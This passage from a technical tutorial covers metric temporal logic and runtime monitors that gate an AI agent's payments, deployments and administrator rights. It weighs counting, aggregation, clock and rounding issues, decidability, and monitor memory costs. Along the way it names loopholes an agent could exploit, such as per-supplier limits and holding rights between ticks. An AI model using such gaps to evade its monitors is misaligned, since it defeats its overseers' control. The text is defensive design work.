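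To write a rule that an approval covers at most five payments and expires after a day, the company would need UT's past counterpart. At each payment, the rule would require an approval within the past 1440 minutes, with fewer than five payments between that approval and the current payment. A count over a fixed interval would not work because counting starts at the approval, which may be ten minutes or ten hours old. A new approval would allow five more payments.

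Madnani and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can decide whether some finite trace satisfies a given formula with both operators. Even for plain MTL, the computation required grows faster than any tower of exponentials. Excluding single-point intervals, such as [30,30], keeps it below a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

*When Do You Start Counting?* deals with counting windows that begin after the present. The company might want to limit rollbacks between one and two hours after a deployment, when the first users return. Madnani and colleagues had shown that counting from the present cannot always express such limits in pointwise semantics with only future operators. Ho and Madnani proved that it can if the trace contains certain additional events, each exactly one time unit before another event. They suggest adding empty events to the system's model and note that the problem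 disappears in continuous semantics. Earlier work had already shown that past and future counting operators together are enough in pointwise semantics. A tool that counts only from the present may therefore be enough in principle, but rewriting rules for it is complicated enough that a tool that accepts the interval [60,120] directly is a better choice.

Counting operators also differ in whether they include the present event. Madnani and colleagues include it when the interval contains 0, while Ho and Madnani start with the next event. A rule that forbids three payments within an hour, starting with the present one, therefore needs a threshold of three under the first definition and two under the second. Using the wrong threshold changes the company's limit by one payment.

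### Numbering the payments

A log can also make counting easy for plain MTL if the payment system numbers each payment 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A window contains at least three payments exactly when it contains all three numbers, so the limit becomes

not (once[0,59] pay₀ and once[0,59] pay₁ and once[0,59] pay₂).

In the example log, the payments of 10:00, 10:50 and 11:40 get the numbers 0, 1 and 2. At 11:40 the past hour contains payments 1 and 2 but not payment 0, so the rule holds. The formula has only k + 1 parts, and it also counts payments in the same minute separately. Ho and Madnani use such repeating numbers in a proof, where small automata track them.

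This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the numbers add information that the original log lacked. The agent should not supply these numbers itself, just as it should not supply file digests or computed deadlines.

### Counts and sums over data

None of these formulas can limit the amount of money the agent spends. MFOTL can, if it has aggregation, which computes a count or sum over the data of all matching events in a window. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe MonPoly, a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. Their example rule says that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in total within 30 days. MonPoly receives the description of a violation:

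`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,30] (withdraw(u,a) AND tp(i))) AND NOT s <= 10000`

Here s is the sum of the amounts a, computed separately for each user u. The variables after the semicolon determine which actions the limit counts together. If the company wrote a similar rule for payments and grouped them by supplier, the agent could spend $9,000 on each of ten suppliers without breaking it.

Basin and colleagues run the formula on this log, with timestamps in days.

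| Day | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice 6,000 |
| 20 | Bob 300 and Dan 300 |
| 20 | Charlie 2,000 |
| 30 | Alice 6,000 |
| 60 | Charlie 9,000 |

MonPoly reports Alice on day 30, with a sum of 12,000. Charlie withdrew 11,000, but his two withdrawals are 40 days apart.

Without the predicate tp(i), the formula would miss Alice's violation. MFOTL works with sets, which contain each element only once, so her two withdrawals would appear as a single pair (Alice, 6000) and the sum would be 6,000. The predicate adds the position of each log entry, so the set contains both (Alice, 6000, 0) and (Alice, 6000, 3), and the sum is 12,000. Because the brackets group tp(i) with withdraw(u,a), i is the position of the past withdrawal. If i were the position of the present event, both withdrawals would have the same position and would again be counted only once.

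Positions don't distinguish identical events within the same entry. Bob's and Dan's withdrawals share an entry, and if Bob had withdrawn $300 twice in it, MonPoly would count only $300. The same could happen at the company when the agent pays two equal invoices from the same supplier in one batch. If each payment event carries a unique transaction number, the payments remain distinct.

Basin and colleagues state the rule's limits in two slightly different ways. The mathematical formula uses the window [0,30) and requires a sum below 10,000, while the file for MonPoly uses [0,30] and allows exactly 10,000. With daily timestamps, [0,30] covers 31 dates. If a log has Unix timestamps, MonPoly reads numbers without a unit as seconds, so a 30-day window must be written [0,30d].

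MonPoly evaluates the formula at every event, including events that don't involve Alice. If somebody else withdrew money on day 35, it would report her again, because both of her withdrawals would still be in the window. An auditor can get one report for each withdrawal that exceeds the limit by adding the condition that the user is withdrawing money now.

For a limit on the number of actions, CNT replaces SUM. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule for an agent that controls physical devices and may operate each device at most twice in six hours:

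`(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d,s))) AND c >= 3`

They tested it on a log they wrote themselves, with timestamps in hours. The variable d is the device, and s appears to be the call number.

| Hour | Event | Count over the past six hours | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | actuate(7,1) | 1 | no |
| 2 | actuate(7,2) | 2 | no |
| 5 | actuate(7,3) | 3 | yes |

The log continues with calls at hours 30, 33 and 40, none of which brings the count to three. Like tp(i), the numbers in s ensure that otherwise identical calls are counted separately. If every call were recorded as actuate(7,1), the set would contain one element, so the count would stay at 1 however often the agent operated the device.

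The window [0,6] includes both ends, so calls at hours 0, 3 and 6 would also produce a report. A window of [0,6) would allow a third call exactly six hours after the first. Adapting the rule to the company's payments requires a window of [0,59] minutes, a transaction number in place of s, and no grouping by supplier, so that all the agent's payments count together. A monitor for such a rule must store the events still in the window, so its memory use depends on how many there are.

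### Limits on accumulated time

Some limits apply to the total time a condition holds. Suppose an agent may hold administrator rights for at most 30 minutes in any eight-hour period. Counting how often it receives these rights wouldn't show whether it stayed within the limit, because a single grant could last five hours.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator for such limits to signal temporal logic, a relative of MTL for measured quantities such as voltage. The formula $C_I^{\tau}\,\varphi$ is true when φ holds for at least τ time units in total during the interval I. Time proceeds in equal steps, and the operator counts the steps at which φ is true.

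The operator gives a lower bound, so an upper bound has to be stated in terms of the opposite condition. Eight hours contain 480 one-minute steps, and the agent must be without administrator rights for at least 450 of them:

$$C_{[0,479]}^{450}\ \text{not admin}.$$

Off-by-one errors are easy to make in these formulas. Chen and colleagues' main example is an electrical standard under which the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. They use steps of 0.1 milliseconds and require the voltage to stay below that level for at least 600,000 − 16 steps in the interval [0,600000]. But this interval contains 600,001 steps, so the formula allows 17 steps above that level, or 1.7 milliseconds.

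Whether the rule holds at the start of a window depends on the eight hours that follow, but a monitor need not wait that long to find a violation. Chen and colleagues extend an algorithm that tracks which results are still possible given the data so far. In the administrator example, the violation is certain after the 31st minute with these rights, because the window can then contain at most 449 minutes without them.

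For numerical quantities, the algorithm also gives a safety margin, which is how much the measurements could change without changing the verdict. If x must exceed 1 at four or more of seven steps, the margin is the fourth-largest value of x − 1. In one example, these values are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. Chen and colleagues give the margin as 4, but the fourth-largest value is 3.

They also claim that no other temporal logic they know of can express limits on accumulated time. This claim is too strong, because they describe an earlier logic, signal convolution logic, that can, and because ordinary signal temporal logic can do so in discrete time by listing the cases, just as MTL can for payments. Listing the cases for "at least 10 of the 21 steps in [0,20]" takes 352,716 cases, whereas the new operator makes the rule short enough to write and read. On a log with one tick per minute, a counting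 operator can do the same by counting the ticks at which the agent has administrator rights.

Both methods depend on the length of a step. With one-minute steps, an agent that obtains administrator rights just after a tick and gives them up before the next one uses none of its allowance, however often it does so. The company could instead record the length of each period when it ends and add up the lengths with SUM. But that sum counts the full length of a period that began before the window, and it leaves out a period still in progress, so an agent that never gives up its rights would never break the limit. Shorter steps avoid these problems but make the log longer.

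## Choosing between dense and discrete time

The company's log records whole minutes. If it recorded whole hours, the approval at 09:59 on day 1 and the deployment at 09:01 on day 2 would have the timestamps 9 and 33. These differ by 24, so the rule deploy → once[24,∞) approve would appear to hold, although the approval was only 23 hours and 2 minutes old. If both events had come a minute later, at 10:00 and 09:02, the timestamps would be 10 and 33, and the rule would fail.

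In discrete time, timestamps are whole numbers of clock ticks, such as minutes or hours. In dense time, they can be any real (or rational) number. Dense time is more expressive and suits systems whose parts act without a common clock, but many questions that an algorithm can answer in discrete time are undecidable in dense time (Misra, 2018, *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics*).

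### Rounding in the safe direction

When a clock rounds times down to whole ticks, two events recorded D ticks apart were actually more than D − 1 and less than D + 1 ticks apart. The recorded gap is therefore enough to tell whether the true gap meets the rule's time bound, unless the recorded gap equals that bound.

| Rule | Tick | Recorded gap that proves the rule held | Recorded gap that proves a violation |
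|---|---|---|---|
| approval at least 24 hours old | hour | 25 or more | 23 or less |
| approval at most 24 hours old | hour | 23 or less | 25 or more |
| acknowledgement within 5 minutes | minute | 4 or less | 6 or more |
| third payment at least 60 minutes after the first | minute | 61 or more | 59 or less |

A gate should demand the gap in the third column. An auditor who wants to report only certain violations should use the last one.

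The last row is the limit of two payments in any hour. Suppose the agent pays at 10:00:50, 10:30:00 and 11:00:10. The log shows 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00, so the third payment seems to come exactly 60 minutes after the first, which the limit allows. The true gap is 59 minutes and 20 seconds, so the agent broke the limit. Counting payments over [0,60] instead of [0,59] catches the violation.

Rounding the timestamps themselves is a worse remedy. Rounding approvals up and deployments down makes approvals look younger, which is safe for a minimum age but unsafe for a maximum age. This method can't work for a rate limit, because the same payment ends one window and starts another, so it would have to be rounded both up and down.

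With the safe bounds, a gate may hold back a deployment for up to an hour longer than the policy requires if timestamps are hourly, or up to a second longer if they are in seconds. Coarse timestamps also make short deadlines impossible to confirm. Two events with the same hourly timestamp may be 59 minutes apart, so an hourly log can't be used to show that an engineer met a five-minute deadline.

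### Interval ends

A company that switches from whole minutes to exact timestamps has to rewrite some of its intervals.

| Rule | Whole minutes | Dense time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| more than an hour between payments | historically[1,60] not pay | historically(0,60] not pay |
| at most two payments in any hour | count over [0,59] | count over [0,60) |
| approval more than 24 hours old | once[1441,∞) approve | once(1440,∞) approve |

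If the spacing rule kept the interval [1,60], a fast agent that had made no payments in the past hour could make any number of them within one minute. A payment 30 seconds after another, for example, is only half a minute away, so it falls outside the interval. The interval (0,60] prevents this, except for payments with exactly the same timestamp.

Some tools change the operators along with the model of time. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2019) presents the methods behind *Reelay*, a tool whose operators include the present moment in discrete time but exclude it in dense time. The rule pay → historically[0,60] not pay therefore fails at every payment in discrete time, but not in dense time. Ulus also drops the operator "at the previous moment" in dense time, where no moment comes immediately before the present.

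### Simultaneous events

Coarse ticks give different events the same timestamp. Their order in the log then matters, because "since" depends on it. Suppose a reviewer approves version 7 and revokes the approval within the same minute, and a different server records each event. If the merged log lists the revocation first, the approval still counts, and the agent may deploy the version a day later.

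For the rule deploy(v) → (not revoke(v)) since[1440,4320] approve(v), it is safe to list events with the same timestamp in the order approvals, revocations, deployments. Without the minimum age of 1440, no fixed order is safe. The revocation has to come after the approval and before the deployment, but the approval also has to come after the deployment, because it may have happened in that order. Sequence numbers from a single server solve the problem.

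Combining simultaneous events into one entry with several labels causes a different error. The formula (not revoke(v)) since approve(v) requires "not revoke(v)" only in entries after the approval's, so a revocation in the same entry as the approval has no effect. The corrected formula is (not revoke(v)) since (approve(v) and not revoke(v)).

Much of the theory assumes that no two events have the same timestamp. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019) make this assumption in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* to simplify the presentation, and state that their results still hold, with minor changes, if timestamps may be equal.

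### Clocks that disagree

MTL measures only differences between timestamps. Ouaknine and Worrell note in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* that adding a fixed delay to every timestamp never changes whether a trace satisfies a formula. A clock that is always ten minutes fast therefore doesn't affect the result, as long as it stamps every event.

A rule can misjudge the time between two events when different clocks stamp them. Suppose each clock may be wrong by up to two minutes. The approval server's clock is slow and records 09:57 for an approval at 09:59. The deployment server's clock is fast and records 09:57 for a deployment at 09:55 the next day. The approval's recorded age at deployment is exactly 24 hours, but its true age is four minutes less. To be safe, a rule has to tighten each bound by the largest possible disagreement between the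 clocks, four minutes here, plus one tick for rounding. The window [1440,4320] becomes [1445,4315].

Tighter bounds don't correct events logged in the wrong order. Suppose a reviewer revokes an approval at 12:00, but a fast clock stamps the revocation 12:02. If the agent deploys at 12:01, the log shows the deployment before the revocation, and the rule appears to hold.

One machine could instead timestamp all events as they arrive. An approval that arrives late then appears newer than it is, which is safe when a rule sets a minimum age. When a rule sets a maximum age, the company has to subtract the longest delivery delay from the bound. A gate can't detect a revocation that hasn't arrived yet, so it should query the approval server directly before each deployment.

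Clock changes cause errors even on one machine. If an administrator sets the clock back, timestamps can decrease, and the log is no longer a timed trace. If the log uses local time, an approval at 09:59 on the day before clocks go forward seems 24 hours and 1 minute old at 10:00 the next day, although only 23 hours and 1 minute have passed. Coordinated universal time (UTC) has no seasonal changes.

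### Pointwise and continuous semantics

Pointwise semantics evaluates formulas only at recorded events, while continuous semantics evaluates them at every moment. The difference matters when an operator such as "always" makes a formula apply between events.

Suppose the bank settles each payment exactly one day later and should settle nothing else. A natural formula is

always (pay ↔ eventually[1440,1440] settle),

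where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The log contains a payment at minute 2040 and settlements at minutes 3480 and 3500. The settlement at 3480 belongs to the payment, and the one at 3500 belongs to nothing.

| Moment | pay | eventually[1440,1440] settle | Recorded event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | true | true | yes |
| 2060 | false | true | no |
| 3480 | false | false | yes |
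| 3500 | false | false | yes |

The formula is true under pointwise semantics, because its two sides agree at all three recorded events, but false under continuous semantics, because they differ at minute 2060. To catch the unexplained settlement under pointwise semantics, the company needs a past operator, as in settle → once[1440,1440] pay.

The labels may also need different meanings in the two semantics. *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic* (Ouaknine and Worrell, 2008) uses the example of a traffic light. In continuous semantics, "green" can mean that the light is green, and it stays true until the light changes. In pointwise semantics, "green" is the event that turns the light green, so a rule about how long the light stays green has to refer to the next "red" event. Similarly, if a log records when an agent receives and returns administrator rights, the rule should refer to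 those two events rather than to an "admin" condition that holds between them.

Pointwise semantics suits gates, since a gate reaches a verdict only when the agent proposes an action.

### Finding rules that conflict

Suppose the security team requires every approval to be at least 24 hours old, and the compliance team voids approvals after 8 hours. An approval given at 09:59 on day 1 expires at 17:59 that day, but can't be used until 09:59 on day 2. A gate that enforces both rules blocks every deployment, and nobody discovers the conflict until the agent first tries to deploy.

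A satisfiability check, which tests whether any trace makes a formula true, can find such conflicts in advance. The formula should require at least one deployment, because a trace without deployments satisfies both rules.

The result depends on how the teams wrote their rules. If they wrote deploy → once[1440,∞) approve and deploy → once[0,480] approve, the check finds a trace with a deployment that satisfies both, such as one with approvals at minutes 0 and 1400 and a deployment at minute 1440. A different approval satisfies each rule, which is the loophole described earlier. If the security team meant that the latest approval must be at least a day old, it should write deploy → (not approve) since[1440,∞) approve. The check then finds that no trace with a deployment satisfies both rules.

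In this example, comparing the two intervals by hand is enough. With dozens of rules, some about deadlines and others about spacing, a conflict may appear only when several rules are combined, so an algorithm is more reliable. It is best to run the check for one fixed version, with plain labels, because once formulas contain variables that range over all versions, no algorithm can decide satisfiability in general, even without time intervals.

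A successful check doesn't show that the rules work in all circumstances. Suppose engineers must acknowledge every alert within five minutes, and a tool enforces gaps of more than ten minutes between acknowledgements. A trace with a single alert can satisfy both rules. But with alerts at minutes 0, 6 and 12, the third acknowledgement can't come before minute 22, five minutes after its deadline. The check finds this conflict only if somebody adds the three alerts to the formula.

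A related task is model checking, which means determining whether every trace that a model of the system can produce satisfies a rule. The model is usually a timed automaton, a machine with finitely many states and some clocks that it can read and reset.

### What an algorithm can decide

Whether a satisfiability algorithm exists depends on the operators, the intervals, the model of time and the length of the traces. Ouaknine and Worrell's paper on finite words and their 2008 survey cover most of the cases below.

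| Formulas | Time and traces | Can an algorithm decide satisfiability? |
|---|---|---|
| MTL | dense, continuous semantics | no |
| MTL, future operators only | dense, pointwise, infinite traces | no |
| MTL, future operators only | dense, pointwise, finite traces | yes, at a cost that outgrows any tower of exponentials |
| MTL with past operators | dense, pointwise, finite traces | no |
| the same, without single-point intervals on past operators | dense, pointwise, finite traces, strictly increasing timestamps | yes |
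| MITL (MTL without single-point intervals) | dense | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL with finite intervals only | dense, continuous semantics | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL with past operators | dense, pointwise, total duration limited in advance | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL | discrete | yes, EXPSPACE-complete |

"EXPSPACE-complete" means that memory exponential in the length of the formula is enough, and that some formulas really need that much.

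The first row holds even for finite traces, according to *Making Metric Temporal Logic Rational* (2017). The second row was an open question when Ouaknine and Worrell published *On the Decidability of Metric Temporal Logic*, and they answered it in 2006. The result on past operators without single-point intervals comes from *On the Decidability and Complexity of Some Fragments of Metric Temporal Logic* by Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2013). The result on limited duration comes from Ho and colleagues.

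These results mostly help the company, because its approval rules and deadlines use wide intervals and so fall under MITL. The problem is easier still if every interval starts at 0 or runs to infinity, as in [0,30] or [1440,∞). Ouaknine and Worrell report that memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough for such formulas with future operators under continuous semantics. A company that only wants to know whether its rules can work together for a year can also use the result on limited duration, which allows exact distances and past operators.

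Model checking can be possible where satisfiability isn't. Under continuous semantics, an algorithm can check a timed automaton against the rule "whenever the agent requests a lock, it gets the lock within one time unit and releases it exactly one unit later". This rule is a coflat formula, and model checking for coflat formulas is EXPSPACE-complete. Ouaknine and Worrell show that model checking is also possible for Safety MTL over infinite pointwise traces. In Safety MTL, every until has a time limit once the formula is rewritten so that negations apply only to single events. Their *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* (2006) shows that satisfiability is decidable for this logic as well.

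### How exact distances encode a computer

The negative results come from intervals such as [1,1], which require an exact distance in time. A formula with such intervals can describe the run of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of unlimited length.

The formula encodes the whole tape in one time unit and the tape after the machine's next step in the following unit. If the tape contains 1, 0, 1 and the machine reads the middle cell, writes a 1 there and moves right, the following unit encodes 1, 1, 1.

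| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 at time 0.2 | 0 at time 0.4, machine here | 1 at time 0.6 |
| After the step | 1 at time 1.2 | 1 at time 1.4 | 1 at time 1.6, machine here |

The formula requires each cell that the machine doesn't touch to hold the same symbol exactly one unit later. Its other parts describe the starting tape, list the machine's instructions and require the machine to halt eventually. In dense time, one unit can hold any number of cells. Some trace therefore satisfies the formula if and only if the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

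Under pointwise semantics with only future operators, the encoding has the same flaw that left the unexplained settlement undetected. The formula can ensure that no cell disappears, but it allows an extra symbol at time 1.5 if the log has no event at time 0.5. It therefore describes a machine whose tape may gain symbols by mistake. A past operator with an exact distance can rule out the extra symbols, so adding past operators makes satisfiability undecidable even for finite traces.

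Ouaknine and Worrell found an algorithm for formulas without past operators on finite traces, contradicting earlier claims that none could exist. It turns the formula into an automaton that starts a new copy of itself, with its own clock, for each requirement still to be met. For example, each alert starts a copy that waits for its acknowledgement. The number of copies has no limit, so a plain search might never end.

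But if one collection of copies contains the equivalent of another, the smaller collection can achieve everything the larger one can, so the search can ignore the larger one. Higman's lemma guarantees that in any infinite sequence of such collections, some earlier one fits inside a later one, so the search must end. It can take extremely long, because formulas can still encode machines with insertion errors, and a comparable question about those machines is already that hard.

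MITL avoids the problem because its intervals have some width. Under continuous semantics, once[9,10] p stays true for at least one time unit after it becomes true, so a program has to remember only a limited number of changes. But once[10,10] p changes as often as p did ten units ago, which may be any number of times.

The encoding fails in discrete time because a time unit contains only a fixed number of ticks, so the cells of a long tape can't all have their own timestamps.

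An exact distance in dense time is also of little use in practice, since clocks with limited precision can't confirm it. The company can instead require settlement between 1439 and 1441 minutes after the payment.

### When whole ticks are enough

Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992), in *What good are digital clocks?*, asked what follows for a system in real time if somebody has shown it correct only at whole-number times. Their method, digitisation, considers several ways of rounding the same trace. *A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) gives the definition. For a threshold ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1, a timestamp x becomes

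$$[x]_\varepsilon = \begin{cases} \lfloor x \rfloor & \text{if } x \le \lfloor x \rfloor + \varepsilon \\ \lceil x \rceil & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The same ε applies to every timestamp in a trace, and the trace's digitisations are the results of using each possible ε. The approval in the log comes at 9 + 59/60 hours and the deployment at 33 + 1/60 hours.

| Threshold ε | Approval | Deployment | Recorded age |
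|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/60 | 10 | 34 | 24 |
| from 1/60 to just below 59/60 | 10 | 33 | 23 |
| from 59/60 to 1 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

The hourly log at the start of this section corresponds to ε = 1, which always rounds down and hides the violation. Checking all digitisations finds it.

*A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) explains that checking a system in discrete time gives the same answer as checking it in dense time if the system's set of traces is closed under digitisation and the rule is closed under inverse digitisation. The first condition means that all digitisations of a trace in the set are also in the set. The second means that a trace satisfies the rule whenever all its digitisations do.

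Many of the company's rules meet this condition. Digitisation rounds a gap that isn't a whole number to the whole number below or above it, depending on ε. A gap is therefore at least 24 hours if and only if all its digitisations are. The same holds for "at most 24 hours", so minimum ages, maximum ages, response deadlines and rate limits all meet the condition if their bounds are whole numbers. Rules that concern only the order of events also meet it, because digitisation keeps the order of the entries.

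Rules with a two-sided window can fail the condition when several events could satisfy them. Suppose the rule is deploy → once[24,72] approve, and the agent deploys at hour 100, with the only approvals 23.5 and 72.5 hours earlier. Neither approval is in the window, so the deployment violates the rule. The recorded ages are 23 and 72 if ε is below 0.5, and 24 and 73 otherwise. Every digitisation therefore has one approval in the window, and the discrete check misses the violation. The rule (not approve) since[24,72] approve avoids this because only the latest approval counts. Rules that require an exact distance can fail in the same way, for example when an approval must be exactly 24 hours old and the approvals are 23.5 and 24.5 hours old.

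Checking satisfiability with whole-tick traces requires only that the rules be closed under digitisation. If a dense trace satisfies such rules, its digitisations do too, so a search through whole-tick traces will find one. The 24-to-72-hour window qualifies because a gap between 24 and 72 hours stays in that range after rounding. The tick has to divide every bound, so a company that also has a five-minute deadline could search with one-minute ticks.

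Strict bounds can cause false conflicts when time is discrete. For example, if an approval must be more than one hour and less than two hours old, an age of 90 minutes satisfies the rule, but a search over whole hours finds no valid age. Searching in half-hour steps solves this.

### Checking a log is always possible

An auditor can check a finite log even when satisfiability is undecidable, because the audit concerns one trace rather than all possible traces. In a log with n entries, evaluating a window operator at one entry means reading at most n entries, so a program that follows the definitions needs at most about n² steps per operator. This works for timestamps in whole minutes or exact fractions of a second, and for rules with exact distances and past operators. Ulus provides working monitors for past operators in both dense and discrete time.

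Undecidability matters for a monitor that must report a violation as soon as no continuation of the log can satisfy the rule. Such a monitor has to decide whether a satisfying continuation exists, which is a form of the satisfiability problem. This gives Ho and colleagues a reason to limit their monitoring procedure to violations that are evident from the log itself. A gate whose rules concern only the past doesn't have this problem, because the log up to the proposed action determines the verdict.

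## What it costs to monitor a timed rule

A monitor that runs beside the agent for months can't keep the whole log in memory and search it at every event. It has to store just enough of the past to evaluate its rule, and that amount depends mainly on the rule's time interval.

If approvals expire after 24 hours, the condition is once[0,1440] approve, and the monitor has to store only the time of the latest approval, because if that one has expired, so have all the others. If approvals must be at least 24 hours old, the condition is once[1440,∞) approve, and the monitor has to store only the time of the earliest approval, since all the others are more recent.

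For the window from 24 to 72 hours, neither the earliest nor the latest approval time is enough. Suppose a reviewer approves at minutes 0, 3000 and 4400, and the agent deploys at minute 4500. The earliest approval is 4500 minutes old and has expired, and the latest is 100 minutes old and doesn't count yet. Only the approval at minute 3000 allows the deployment. The monitor therefore keeps a queue of approvals less than 24 hours old. When an approval reaches 24 hours, it leaves the queue and replaces any older approval the monitor was using, because the newer one expires later.

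| Condition | What the monitor stores | True at time t when |
|---|---|---|
| once[0,b] p | the latest time L of p | t − L ≤ b |
| once[a,∞) p | the earliest time E of p | t − E ≥ a |
| once[a,b] p, with a > 0 | a queue of the times of p less than a ago, and the latest time M of p at least a ago | t − M ≤ b |
| q since[a,b] p | the same as for once[a,b] p, but the monitor clears it whenever q is false, before it records a new p | the same test |

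### How long the queue can get

In discrete time, the queue needs only one entry per tick, however many events share the tick. With timestamps in minutes and a minimum age of 24 hours, it has at most 1440 entries. In dense time, the queue has no such limit, because any number of events can have different timestamps within the same minute.

Ulus avoids storing most of these entries by recording when the condition will be true instead of when the events happened. An approval at minute 599 makes once[1440,4320] approve true from minute 2039 to minute 4919, so the monitor marks that period. When a deployment happens, the monitor checks whether the current time is in a marked period. The deployment in the example log happens at minute 1981, outside any marked period, so it breaks the rule. If a revocation must cancel earlier approvals, the monitor deletes all marks when a revocation arrives.

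The monitor can merge marked periods that overlap. If a reviewer approves something every ten minutes all day, the monitor stores only the start and end of one long period. Each approval marks 2880 minutes, and no mark reaches more than 4320 minutes into the future, so at most two separate periods can fit. The same limit holds in dense time.

Merging doesn't help when a rule requires an exact time distance. Under the rule settle → once[1440,1440] pay, each payment allows settlement only at the moment exactly one day later. In dense time these moments never overlap, so the monitor has to store every payment of the past day. Ho and colleagues cite a proof that a monitor for full MTL in dense time can keep its memory independent of the log's length only if the number of events per time unit has a limit. They assume that whoever sets up the monitor knows this limit.

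### Counting with a ring

As shown earlier, a payment breaks a limit of k payments in any window of length w exactly when the payment k places before it is less than w ago. The monitor therefore needs only the times of the last k payments. It can keep these times in a ring, an array in which each new entry overwrites the oldest one. As a gate, it works like this:

```
ring = array of k timestamps, all set to −∞
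next = 0

on a proposed payment at time t:
    if t − ring[next] < w:
        refuse
    else:
        ring[next] = t
        next = (next + 1) mod k
        allow
```

The company allows at most two payments in any hour, so k is 2 and w is 60. The table shows the three payments in the log and then two more attempts.

| Proposed at | t | ring[next] | Difference | Result | Ring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
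| 10:00 | 2040 | −∞ | none | allow | 2040, −∞ |
| 10:50 | 2090 | −∞ | none | allow | 2040, 2090 |
| 11:40 | 2140 | 2040 | 100 | allow | 2140, 2090 |
| 11:45 | 2145 | 2090 | 55 | refuse | 2140, 2090 |
| 11:50 | 2150 | 2090 | 60 | allow | 2140, 2150 |

The gate doesn't record the 11:45 payment, because it never took place. A monitor that only reports violations has to record it, and would report the 11:50 payment too.

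Each check takes one subtraction and one comparison, whatever k is. With k = 100 and timestamps of 8 bytes, the ring takes up 800 bytes, whether the agent attempts one payment a day or a million a second. It also counts payments with the same timestamp separately. (A token bucket stores only two numbers, but it enforces a different limit.)

### Exact and approximate sums

The ring works because the limit determines how many payments matter. With a limit on an amount of money, that number isn't fixed, since $10,000 could be ten payments or a million payments of one cent. To compute an exact sum over the past 24 hours, a monitor can add each new amount to a running total and subtract it when it leaves the window, so it has to store every payment in the window. At 1,000 payments a second, that is 86.4 million payments, or about 1.4 gigabytes with 8 bytes each for the timestamp and the amount.

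The monitor can often limit its memory use without losing accuracy. If timestamps are whole seconds, all payments in the same second leave the window together, so the monitor can store one total per second. That takes 86,400 totals, or about 700 kilobytes, at any event rate. If a gate enforces the limit and every payment is at least one dollar, the window can contain at most 10,000 payments. A second rule that limits the number of payments has the same effect.

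Otherwise the monitor can use larger buckets, such as one total per minute. A 24-hour window touches at most 1,441 buckets, which take up less than 12 kilobytes. The oldest bucket usually lies partly outside the window, and the monitor can't separate out the payments that are too old. If it counts the whole bucket, the result is too high by at most the amount paid in that minute. At a steady 1,000 equal payments a second, the error is below 0.07%.

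The error can be much larger if payments come in bursts. Suppose the agent pays $9,000 within one minute and then nothing for a day. For up to a minute after those payments leave the 24-hour window, the estimate is still $9,000, although the true sum is zero. This error is acceptable in a gate, because the estimate is the exact sum for a window at most one minute longer than 24 hours. The gate never allows a payment that breaks the limit, and it refuses payments for at most a minute longer than necessary. If the oldest bucket were left out, the estimate could be too low and the gate would let some violations through.

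To bound the error as a percentage, even in bursts, the company can use an exponential histogram, in which older buckets contain more events. Every event starts as a bucket of size 1. When there are 102 buckets of one size, the monitor merges the two oldest of them into a bucket of twice that size. Each bucket stores its size and the time of its newest event, and the monitor deletes the bucket when that event leaves the window.

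Only the oldest bucket can then contain events from outside the window. If its size is $2^r$, at least one of its events is still inside, so the count is too high by at most $2^r - 1$. There are also at least 100 newer buckets of every smaller size, which together contain at least

$$100\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{r-1}) = 100\,(2^r - 1)$$

events. The count is therefore less than 1% too high. For 86.4 million events there are at most 20 sizes and 2,020 buckets, which take up about 32 kilobytes. The method also works for sums of whole dollars, if a payment of $200 counts as 200 events.

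### Formulas with several operators

A general monitor has to handle any formula, including those with one window operator inside another. For formulas about the past, it usually computes the truth value of each part of the formula at every event, starting with the smallest parts. If the formula has no time intervals, the monitor needs only the values from the current event and the previous one. For example, "once p" is true now if p is true now or if "once p" was true at the previous event.

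Thati and Roşu extended this method to time intervals, as Basin, Bhatt and colleagues explain in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*. Suppose the formula is once[2,3] p, p holds at time 0, and the next event, at time 2, is something else. To evaluate the formula at time 2, the monitor shifts the interval back by two ticks and uses the value of once[0,1] p at time 0. The gap between events can't be known in advance, so the monitor stores a value for every possible shift of the interval.

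| Condition | At time 0 | At time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| once[2,3] p | false | true, copied from once[0,1] p |
| once[1,2] p | false | true, copied from once[0,0] p |
| once[0,1] p | true | false, since the previous event was more than 1 tick ago |
| once[0,0] p | true | false, since the previous event was more than 0 ticks ago |

For once[1440,4320] approve, the monitor stores 4,321 truth values, or about 540 bytes, regardless of the event rate. The method requires discrete time, because in dense time an interval has infinitely many shifts. Finer ticks also require more memory and computation. With timestamps in seconds, the same window needs 259,201 truth values, and the monitor may have to update all of them at every event.

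Ulus uses marked periods instead, in a sequential network with one node for each part of the formula. The nodes for window operators store marked periods, and the others store a single truth value. At each event, every node reads the outputs of the nodes below it and updates its own state.

### Why future operators delay verdicts

A monitor may have to wait 30 minutes for a verdict on the receipt rule, pay → eventually[0,30] receipt. The limits of nested future operators add up. If an engineer must acknowledge an alert within five minutes and then close it within a day, the verdict can take 1445 minutes.

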